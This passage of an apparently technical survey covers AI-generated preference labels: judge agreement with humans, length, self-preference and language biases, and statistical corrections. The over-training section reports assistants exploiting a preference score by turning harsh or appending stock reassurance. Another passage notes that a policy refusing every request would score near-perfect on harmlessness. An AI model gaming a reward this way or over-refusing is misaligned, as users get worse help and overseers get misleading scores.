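| 122 billion | 88.3% | 93.7% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| 397 billion | 85.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% | 62.6% |

The smallest model does no better than chance on any of the four tests. Scores on most tests improve most between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and they improve little on any test above 27 billion. Size predicts performance poorly across model families, since the 4-billion-parameter model beats the much larger Llama-4-Maverick by 14 points on JudgeBench.

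Newer models have become much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which response a person will choose in an open conversation. Gemma-4-31B beats its predecessor, Gemma-3-27B, by 21 points on JudgeBench and 13 on RewardBench 2, but by only 2.9 on Arena votes, and it is 0.4 points worse on Anthropic's dialogue data. Agreement with human labels has improved more on summaries, where the newer model gains 12 points.

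A comparison with 2023 shows no progress on dialogue. The dialogue pairs come from the Anthropic dataset that Lee and colleagues used, where PaLM 2 agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of helpfulness pairs. None of the 21 judges tested in 2026 exceeded 64.2%. On summaries, also from a shared dataset, the best current judge reached 72.9%, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 on confident pairs. The studies differ in their samples, prompts and treatment of ties, so the newer judges are probably not worse. But these differences would not hide a rise in agreement as large as the one on mathematics.

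### Ties, priorities and real disagreement

Ties account for some of the low figures. In the study by Cao and colleagues, judges could declare a tie, but every label in the accuracy test named a winner, so a tie never matched the label. Without ties, scores far below 50%, such as 33.7% for Qwen3.5-4B on summaries, would be hard to explain unless the judge often failed to give a readable verdict. Ties also explain why current judges average only 62.1% on human votes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored 85% on decided votes in 2023.

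A second experiment in the study gives an idea of how much ties matter. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. For each dataset, they then fitted a formula that weighs these answers and predicts the label:

P(A preferred) = σ(c + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, and c is a constant. The formula always favors one response, so it produces no ties. Average agreement with the MT-Bench votes rose from 62.1% to 78.5%. Average agreement with the Arena votes rose only from 60.4% to 63.8%, and the best judge reached 67.2%. Ties and wrong priorities of the kind that fixed weights can correct do not explain most of the disagreement with Arena visitors.

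Agreement of 67% with visitors' votes may be close to the highest any judge could reach. If so, two visitors judging the same pair would agree between 56% and 67% of the time. Nobody can check this from the votes, because on Chatbot Arena only the visitor who asked the question votes on the answers.

On JudgeBench, the fitted formula lowered average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%. Changing the weights given to clarity and detail can't help a judge that can't identify the correct answer.

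To study disagreement among people, Cao and colleagues showed seven raters 23 pairs of responses, including 21 chosen because the models were divided over them. On those 21, two raters chose the same winner 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on 92.8% of questions about particular qualities. In one case, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. The first response explains that a language model has no concept of response time and offers help with setting an alarm, while the second promises the reminder. All seven raters found the first more open about its limitations and the second more direct, yet they split three to four over which was better, and the models split 10 to 11.

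That pair comes from RewardBench, whose label favours the first response. There is a good argument for the label, since an assistant without a timer would be making a false promise. But the prompt doesn't specify whether the assistant has a timer, so the case shows that a benchmark label can also be an opinion.

Models show a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues left out two judges with severe position bias and found that when two of the remaining judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of questions about the responses' qualities. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from how judges rank the qualities, not from what they notice. The average overstates the support for this view because it includes only answers that both judges kept when the order of the responses was swapped, and it covers many qualities that seldom decide a verdict. Agreement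 between these judges fell to 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer. Different priorities would explain the reminder case, but many other disagreements are about facts.

Zhang and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels, which have no tie option, cannot show how many raters saw no real difference between the responses. For example, if 60% of raters choose response A, then 60% might prefer A and 40% might prefer B. But it's also possible that 35% prefer A, 15% prefer B, and the other 50% see no difference and pick at random. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but in the second, a judge that calls the pair a tie would match the most common opinion.

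### Expert raters

Specialists are better placed than crowdworkers to know which response is right in their field, but how often model judges agree with them varies. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers from several AI tools, and three current models made the same comparisons. The study used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the models and the specialists ranked the tools. Tau is the share of tool pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

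| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Tool pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

The last column converts tau on the assumption that no tools tied. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but misranked the others. GPT-5.5 did worse than a random order would on average, which the researchers attribute to a preference for its own answers. All three judges tended to report larger differences between tools than the specialists did. Rankings can change a lot when tools are nearly equal, so a low tau doesn't mean that a judge was wrong about most individual answers. But anyone using one of these judges to choose between the second-best and third-best tools could easily have chosen wrongly.

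The drug discovery study used scores instead of pairwise choices and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest to the human annotators overall, while GPT-5 was furthest from them on every criterion. On completeness, Gemini differed from the human majority in seven of 30 cases and gave a lower score each time, even though the researchers had already resolved ties among the annotators by taking the lowest score.

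Expert ratings may themselves be a weak standard. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers from 1 to 5, and the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.158. Nearly all scores were a 4 or a 5, which left little to rank. The judge came within one point of the experts' average in most cases, but with scores this similar, a judge could do that without reading the answers. A pairwise comparison would have forced the experts to distinguish between answers that they rated equally.

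### Whose preferences the label represents

"Agreement with humans" can mean agreement with graduate students, website visitors or paid crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues analysed ratings of news summaries with a method that distinguished three experts from five crowdworkers by their labelling patterns alone. Increasing a judge's agreement with one of these groups may reduce its agreement with the other.

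Agreement also depends on the instructions given to raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers originally chose the more harmless response. Bai and colleagues told the workers who tested their finished assistants to prefer the less evasive response if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the group's earlier work. The researchers believe the new instruction was the reason, though they had also changed the company that supplied the workers. A judge that agreed perfectly with the earlier labels would have disagreed with many of the later ones.

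Two of the 17 sources of reference labels in the study by Cao and colleagues, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain preferences generated by AI rather than people. The 21 judges matched UltraFeedback's labels on 73.7% of pairs on average, more than on any of the human datasets, but this figure measures how well models agree with other models.

A panel of model judges does not represent a panel of people. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons when the advertisements were labelled, with a kappa of 0.47. Their majority vote predicted human preferences less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on human choices. Voting will not remove a preference that the judges share and people lack.

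A soft label can reflect either the judge's uncertainty or disagreement among people. If a judge gives one of two calculations a probability of 0.6, it is unsure which is correct, and a better judge would move towards 0 or 1. The same probability for one of two replies about a stand mixer could mean that six people in ten would prefer that reply, in which case a better judge would keep the label at 0.6. Even a judge that predicted the group's preferences perfectly would then agree with a single rater only 60% of the time. The preference model learns the same score gap of 0.41 from both labels.

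## Errors that balancing the order leaves, and their effect on trained models

Averaging over both orders removes only the errors that come from order. A judge can still misread a response in either position, or favour it for its length, style or language. The harm to the trained model depends less on the number of these errors than on whether they consistently favour the same kind of response.

Suppose 10% of labels flip at random. If response A should win 80% of comparisons with a certain rival, the labels will show it winning 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 74%. In general, if a share ε of labels flips, a true preference p appears as

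1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

This moves every preference towards one half by the same factor. A response that should be preferred to the same rival 70% of the time appears to be preferred 66% of the time, which still ranks it below A. The developer can recover the lost precision by collecting more labels, about 56% more for close pairs.

A steady bonus for length can make the worse response win more often. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, so it should win 62% of the time, but B is longer and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer response. A now wins only 38% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the 38% more precise. Swapping the order doesn't help either, because the longer response gets the bonus in both positions.

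### How training enlarges a small bias

Reinforcement learning makes a steady bonus matter more than its size in the labels suggests. The objective in the first section is the average score minus τ times the divergence from the reference model. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If long responses receive an undeserved bonus c in their scores, this policy multiplies their odds relative to equally good short responses by e^(c/τ).

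With a length bonus of 0.2, the judge would give the longer of two equally good responses a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.50. An evaluator would need about 400 pairs that differ only in length for this bias to reach two standard errors. With τ = 0.1, however, the odds of a long response would rise by a factor of 7.4, and a reference model that writes long responses half of the time would become a policy that writes them 88% of the time. Lee and colleagues used a weaker penalty, equivalent to a τ of about 0.05, which would raise the share to 98%. Real training moves a policy toward these shares but stops before reaching them.

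### Length and the appearance of substance

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 answers from MT-Bench that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version in front of the old one, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The sample is too small for a precise estimate of GPT-4's failure rate, but GPT-4 clearly failed less often than the other two judges.

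Newer judges may pass this test and still favour longer answers when the padding is less obvious. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini penalised plain filler but chose the longer answer in every pair when the extra words sounded authoritative and added no content. It also always chose the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

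Xu and colleagues then measured how this affects a ranking. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so that they knew how good each answer was, and added empty elaboration to some of them regardless of quality. Fifteen judges compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers checked how many of the five best answers in a set of 30 ranked in the top five. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, ranking by wins put only half of them there, and more comparisons didn't improve the result. The estimated bonus for elaboration was 1.78, enough for an elaborated answer to beat an equally good plain one 86% of the time. The bias was strong in several cheap judges and absent in the frontier ones, including models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8.

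An obvious remedy is to estimate the length bonus from the comparisons and subtract it, as one can do with the order effect. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further information. Their model gives each response a quality θ and a length indicator x, and the log-odds that the judge prefers response a to response b are

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + order effect

Adding δ to the quality of every long response and subtracting δ from the bonus c leaves all of these log-odds unchanged. So if long responses do well, it is impossible to tell from the data whether they are better or the judge favors length. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, and this was still true with 26 times as many comparisons. The order effect can be separated from quality because the same response appears in both positions.

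Statistical corrections for length therefore depend on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Where better answers tend to be longer, the correction also removes some of the credit for quality. In the simulations, it began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. A developer who can control the text can do better by writing the same content at two lengths. This keeps quality fixed while length varies, so the judge's bonus for length can be measured.

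Other recent results differ on how much length bias remains. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They contrast this with the much larger effects reported in 2023, but note that they used a single pairwise rubric. These correlations are surprisingly small, because with 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance, and even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers somewhat if they tend to be more complete. Perhaps combining the two orders cancelled part of the effect. A near-zero correlation on natural answers also doesn't rule out a preference for longer versions of the same content.

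*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* tested the preference for longer responses by expanding responses. Its two Gemini judges and its Llama judge favoured the expanded version (+0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference). Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter response had been cut off, all the judges usually chose the complete one (accuracy 0.88 to 1.00). A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a judge prefers longer responses, or apply a correction measured on another model.

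The same study found that balancing the order by swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial pairs each contain an attractive but wrong response and a plainer correct one.

### A preference for familiar text

Developers often have a model judge its own responses or those of a closely related model, so a preference for its own text would affect both labels and rankings. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They did not conclude that this was self-preference, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

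Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models that recognise their own writing also prefer it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then chose the better summary in pairs that set its own against one by another model or a person, with each pair shown in both orders. In a separate task, each model had to pick out its own summary, which GPT-4 did correctly 73.5% of the time. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at identifying its own summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, which is a good reason to hide authorship from a judge.

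The researchers inferred that the original models favoured themselves because, when they took pairs of judges and added the probabilities each gave to its own summaries, the sum exceeded 1. The sum should be exactly 1 if both judges assess the same summaries equally well and by quality alone. But a weak judge can also push the sum above 1 by guessing. Suppose GPT-4's summaries should beat GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. An accurate GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.70 and a GPT-3.5 that guesses gives its own 0.50, so the sum is 1.20 even though neither judge favours itself. Guessing is a realistic concern because GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

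A later paper, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), controls for quality by subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment from the score a model gives its own response, so that preferring a response that really is better doesn't count as bias. This doesn't correct for guessing, because a model that can't solve a question is likely both to answer it wrongly and to judge responses to it badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) removed this second confound in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability the judge gave to its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer, which was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. The third column below is derived from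 their figures.

| Judge and test | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Of the three Qwen models, the largest has the clearest preference for its own answers. The smallest looks the most biased in the second column only because it was guessing. GPT-4 favored other answers over its own on one of the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained after the control. Several of the larger models kept a substantial bias, so Roytburg and colleagues don't dismiss self-preference as a myth. However, some samples are small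 (58 questions for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU), and on open-ended tasks other models judged which answer was worse.

The preference may extend to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare responses from the same four families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own text. They held the responding family fixed and compared the support it received from its relative with the support it received from the other judges:

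| Responding family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The average advantage of 6.7 points would matter on a leaderboard, since it is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

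Differences in judging skill could still explain part of these results. The Yi models wrote the weakest responses, and a Yi judge that often guessed would raise their support towards 50%, where it stands. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because its responses were also below average but the Gemma judge favoured them more than 50% of the time, and guessing can't raise support above 50%.

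Judges may prefer responses from models in their own family because the wording is familiar. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a response from their own family as to a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. They report this as a descriptive figure and don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

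All four families date from 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten newer judges, including Kimi K2.6, after accounting for quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. Those judges scored by rubric and did not compare pairs. The clinical study in the previous section attributed GPT-5.5's poor rankings to self-preference, but without the kind of control that Roytburg and colleagues used. Choosing a judge from a different family than the policy is a sensible precaution, though it does not remove any preference that the families share.

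### Language

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a language effect in pairwise judging. The researchers used 11,478 multiple-choice questions, professionally translated into 14 languages. They asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and two models built for evaluation, to choose between the correct option and a wrong one, and told them that the language of an answer should not count.

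When both answers were in the same language, judges did best on European languages, less well on Asian ones, and worst on Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to guessing. The amount of training text can't fully explain this ranking, because judges did better on Italian than on Chinese and Japanese. The gaps between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

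In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other was not. The researchers compared accuracy when the correct answer was the English one with accuracy when it was the other. If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, its 75% average does not show the 20-point difference in favour of English. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, judges differed in which answer they favoured. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the language of the question.

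Familiarity explains only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and how improbable the wording was under the model was between −0.3 and −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues found that language still mattered after they controlled for familiarity, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

The test used short multiple-choice options rather than the paragraphs that a chatbot writes, and GPT-5.1 saw the mixed-language pairs in only one order, but the results still matter for training. A judge that is nearly guessing between two Swahili responses makes random errors, so the policy learns little about what makes a good Swahili answer. When one response is in English, a judge that consistently favors one language trains the policy to switch languages.

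### Policies trained on AI labels

In the main comparison by Lee and colleagues, AI labels did not produce clearly worse policies than human labels, despite the many possible errors in AI labels. Human raters ranked responses from a policy trained on AI labels, a policy trained on human labels, and the baseline from which both had started. The baseline had received only supervised training, in which a model imitates example responses.

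| Comparison | Win rate of the first | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, human labels against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

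Before the correction, none of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. The correction fits a curve that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then uses it to estimate the win rate at equal length. It matters most for summaries, which averaged 132 characters for the baseline, 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels. The correction removes more than half of the summarisation gain for both kinds of label, so the drift towards longer summaries occurred with human labels as well as with the AI judge. It also removes any real quality that came with the extra words, a weakness that Xu and colleagues identified. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the correction.

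On harmless dialogue, the baseline was harmless 64% of the time, the policy trained on human labels 76%, and the policy trained on AI labels 88%. The lead of the AI-label policy over the human-label policy was significant and grew slightly after the length correction (91% and 78%). This measure ignores helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%. The result shows that AI labels can teach a model to avoid harm, but not how much helpfulness the model lost.

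Combining the two kinds of label brought no benefit. A summarisation policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and raters had no significant preference between the two policies.

### Why agreement is an incomplete measure

If agreement with people determined the value of a set of labels, the policies should rank in the same order as the judges. The summarisation experiments allow a rough check:

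| Source of labels | Agreement | Accuracy of preference model | Win rate against baseline | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% and 67% | 59% and 63% |
| PaLM 2 Large, base prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Human annotators | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The first row has two values because that labelling method appears in two evaluations. The values differ by four points, so small gaps are weak evidence. Even so, agreement fell by 15 points between the largest and smallest judge, while the win rate fell by three at most and the corrected rate hardly moved. The accuracy of the preference model didn't predict the outcome either. The policy from the 78.0% labels had the less accurate preference model, yet it won the direct comparison described earlier, with a win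 rate of 59%, or 55% after correction for length.

A judge's rate of agreement with people measures how often it errs, but not in which direction. For example, two judges could each disagree with people on 220 of 1,000 pairs, for 78% agreement, in a dataset where people choose the longer response exactly half of the time. If the first judge's errors are scattered, it also chooses the longer response on about 500 pairs. If the second errs only by choosing longer responses, it chooses them on 720 pairs. Training a preference model on the first judge's labels slightly shrinks the differences between its scores, while training it on the second's teaches it that longer responses win 72% of the time. A judge with scattered errors and only 74% agreement would probably provide better training labels than the second judge.

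*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) supports this with real judges. Three of its four models had a length bias, but Skywork did not, and the paper warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences.

Agreement is also measured only on the pairs in the dataset, not on the new text that the policy writes during training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a preference model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result. That test is expensive, and the one or two policies trained per condition here can't establish how much an extra point of agreement improves the policy.

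### Scoring responses during training

Direct scoring, which Lee and colleagues call d-RLAIF, keeps its advantage on summaries after correction for length. The policy trained with it won 65% of comparisons with the baseline, against 59% for the policy trained on pairwise labels from the same small judge, and it won 56% of comparisons between the two policies. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint of the same model, so the policy was in effect learning from its own assessments. Raters still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. Because the raters were people, self-preference in the judge can't have produced this result.

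Direct scoring requires the judge to run throughout training, which is why Lee and colleagues used their smallest model. Scoring can also produce different preferences from comparing. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected separate ratings and direct rankings for the same pairs, and the two disagreed on 60% of comparisons for both people and AI. A developer who switches from comparing to scoring may therefore change what the policy learns. Switching also doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias toward length or familiar wording, because the policy is then trained directly on the judge's score.

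### Over-training and stock phrases

Crowdworkers found the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained on AI labels more harmless than the group's earlier ones trained on human labels. When trained for too long to maximize such a score, though, the assistants developed the harshness described earlier, or ended most replies to provocative prompts with stock reassurance, telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for.

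A single kind sentence probably does improve a reply to a distressed person, and a judge may be right to prefer it. But if the preference model gives that sentence a small bonus regardless of context, the policy can raise its score on almost any prompt by adding the same words, even if every label was correct. The e^(c/τ) calculation shows how quickly a small bonus can make them routine. Judging pairs one at a time also hides the problem, because the judge's input doesn't show that the last thousand replies ended the same way.

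The rewritten principles and the narrower range of soft labels described earlier were partly responses to this behaviour. A larger τ or stopping training earlier would also limit it, but the qualities the developer wants would improve less.

### Whether the labels are needed at all

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection, attributing nearly all of the apparent gain from AI labels to the difference in strength between teacher and judge. The paper examined a recipe that was common among open models at the time. Developers first trained a model to imitate answers from a weaker teacher, such as GPT-3.5, and then applied reinforcement learning with labels from a stronger judge, such as GPT-4. The second stage improved the model, but so did using a better teacher. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers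 outperformed the existing pipelines that used AI feedback.

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues is open to the same objection. PaLM 2 Large judged summaries written by a much smaller policy, but the study did not compare the trained policy with one that imitated PaLM 2 Large's own summaries. Imitation might have achieved part of the 71% win rate without any preference labels.

In their other experiments, there was no stronger model to imitate. The smallest PaLM 2 judged responses for a summarisation policy of its own size, and in helpful dialogue the judge was identical to the starting policy. Both policies still improved, so the labels must have added something, perhaps because recognising a good response is easier than writing one. These gains come from two tasks and one family of models from 2023, and they don't show that labels would have worked better than imitating a strong teacher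 where one existed.

The objection therefore applies mainly to developers with access to a model much better than their own. They should try imitating that model first and count only the improvement beyond imitation as a benefit of the labels. A laboratory training the strongest model available has no better model to imitate, so a judge that can tell which of two responses is better remains useful to it.

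## Checking and correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

A developer whose judge labels 100,000 pairs can usually afford to have people label a few hundred of them. These human labels show how often the judge errs and in which direction, and the developer can use them to correct a win rate computed from all the judge's verdicts. Improving the individual labels used to train a preference model is harder.

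### Designing the audit

The audited pairs should be a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label, since agreement measured on a benchmark or on older data may not carry over. Several people should label each pair under the same principle as the judge, without seeing the judge's verdict, so that the audit also measures how often people agree with each other. The judge should compare every pair in both orders, which gives its flip rate on this data, the share of pairs where its verdict changes with the order.

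Suppose the judge agrees with the majority on 80% of 200 pairs. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Auditing 800 pairs would halve that margin, and auditing 50 would double it to 11 points. If the 200 pairs are split equally among four tasks, each task has only 50, which is enough to detect a task where the judge does no better than chance but not to rank tasks with similar results.

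Developers should still report agreement separately for each task, because the average depends on the mix of tasks. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of chat pairs and 55% of mathematics pairs, and chat makes up four fifths of the data and mathematics the rest, overall agreement is 79%. An audit with equal numbers of both would give 70% unless the developer weights each task by its share of the data.

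### Correcting a win rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often people would prefer system X to system Y. Let q1 be the probability that the judge reports a win for X when people would prefer X, and q0 the probability that it reports a loss when people would prefer Y. If people prefer X on a share θ of pairs, the judge reports a win on a share

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

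θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

If p = 0.60, q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.70, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, so X's apparent lead disappears. In 1,000 such pairs, people prefer X in 500, and the judge labels 450 of these as wins for X. People prefer Y in the other 500, but the judge wrongly labels 150 of these as wins for X, which brings X's total to 600, or 0.60 of all pairs.

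This judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs. A judge with q1 = q0 = 0.80 has the same agreement rate, but it would report the correct 50% here because its errors cancel out.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models. They split the data at random 100 times, measured q0 and q1 on one part, and counted how often the estimated win rates on the other part put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

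| Judge | Share of pairs used to measure q0 and q1 | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With 10% of the pairs, the correction made GPT-4.1's ranking worse. Its raw ranking was already mostly right, and the small sample added more noise than the correction removed.

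### When the correction fails

The correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 compare answers by Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, and estimated q0 = 0.50 and q1 = 0.64 from about 49 human labels. The denominator is 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in p would move the corrected rate by about seven points. The denominator's standard error is also about 0.14, so this sample can't distinguish the judge from one that guesses.

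The correction also fails if the judge's error rates on the audited data differ from those on the data it is applied to. Suppose q0 is 0.70 in the audit but 0.80 on the new pairs. If people are evenly divided, the judge labels 55% of the new pairs as wins, and the correction changes this to 42%, which makes a tie look like a clear loss.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a real comparison. The judges in the study marked single answers to exam questions as right or wrong, a task to which the same formula applies. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the wrong ranking looked certain.

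This happened because q0 + q1 was 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim if the values are low or differ. But similar values do not guarantee a good result. In mathematics, the difference between the values was small enough that it could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

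### Prediction-powered inference

The win-rate correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them as direct evidence of what people prefer. It takes four steps:

1. The evaluator draws a random sample of the pairs and has people label it.
2. The judge labels the sample and all the other pairs.
3. On the sample, the evaluator subtracts the human win rate from the judge's win rate. The difference estimates the judge's bias.
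4. The evaluator subtracts this bias from the judge's win rate on the other pairs.

For example, X might win 61% of 200 sampled pairs according to the judge and 51% according to people, a bias of 10 points. If X wins 60% of 10,000 other pairs according to the judge, subtracting the bias gives an estimate of 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judged rate on other pairs − judged rate on sample)

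Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, 0.51 + (0.60 − 0.61) = 0.50, while setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. PPI++ picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. The next table applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the running example, with a true rate of 50%, 200 human labels and 10,000 other pairs. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

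| Method | 95% margin in points | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | 200 |
| Win-rate correction | ±9.1 | 116 |
| PPI | ±6.1 | 257 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.61) | ±5.5 | 316 |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when the win-rate correction does better than ignoring the judge. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and the true win rate can't be too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, so the correction did worse there. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to meeting them, and GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

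Even with unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ can make a set of human labels worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If wins and errors are balanced, ρ is 2 × agreement − 1, so the limit is 1.56 times at 80% agreement and 2.8 times at 90%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. On the same assumptions, 200 human labels would be worth at most about 231.

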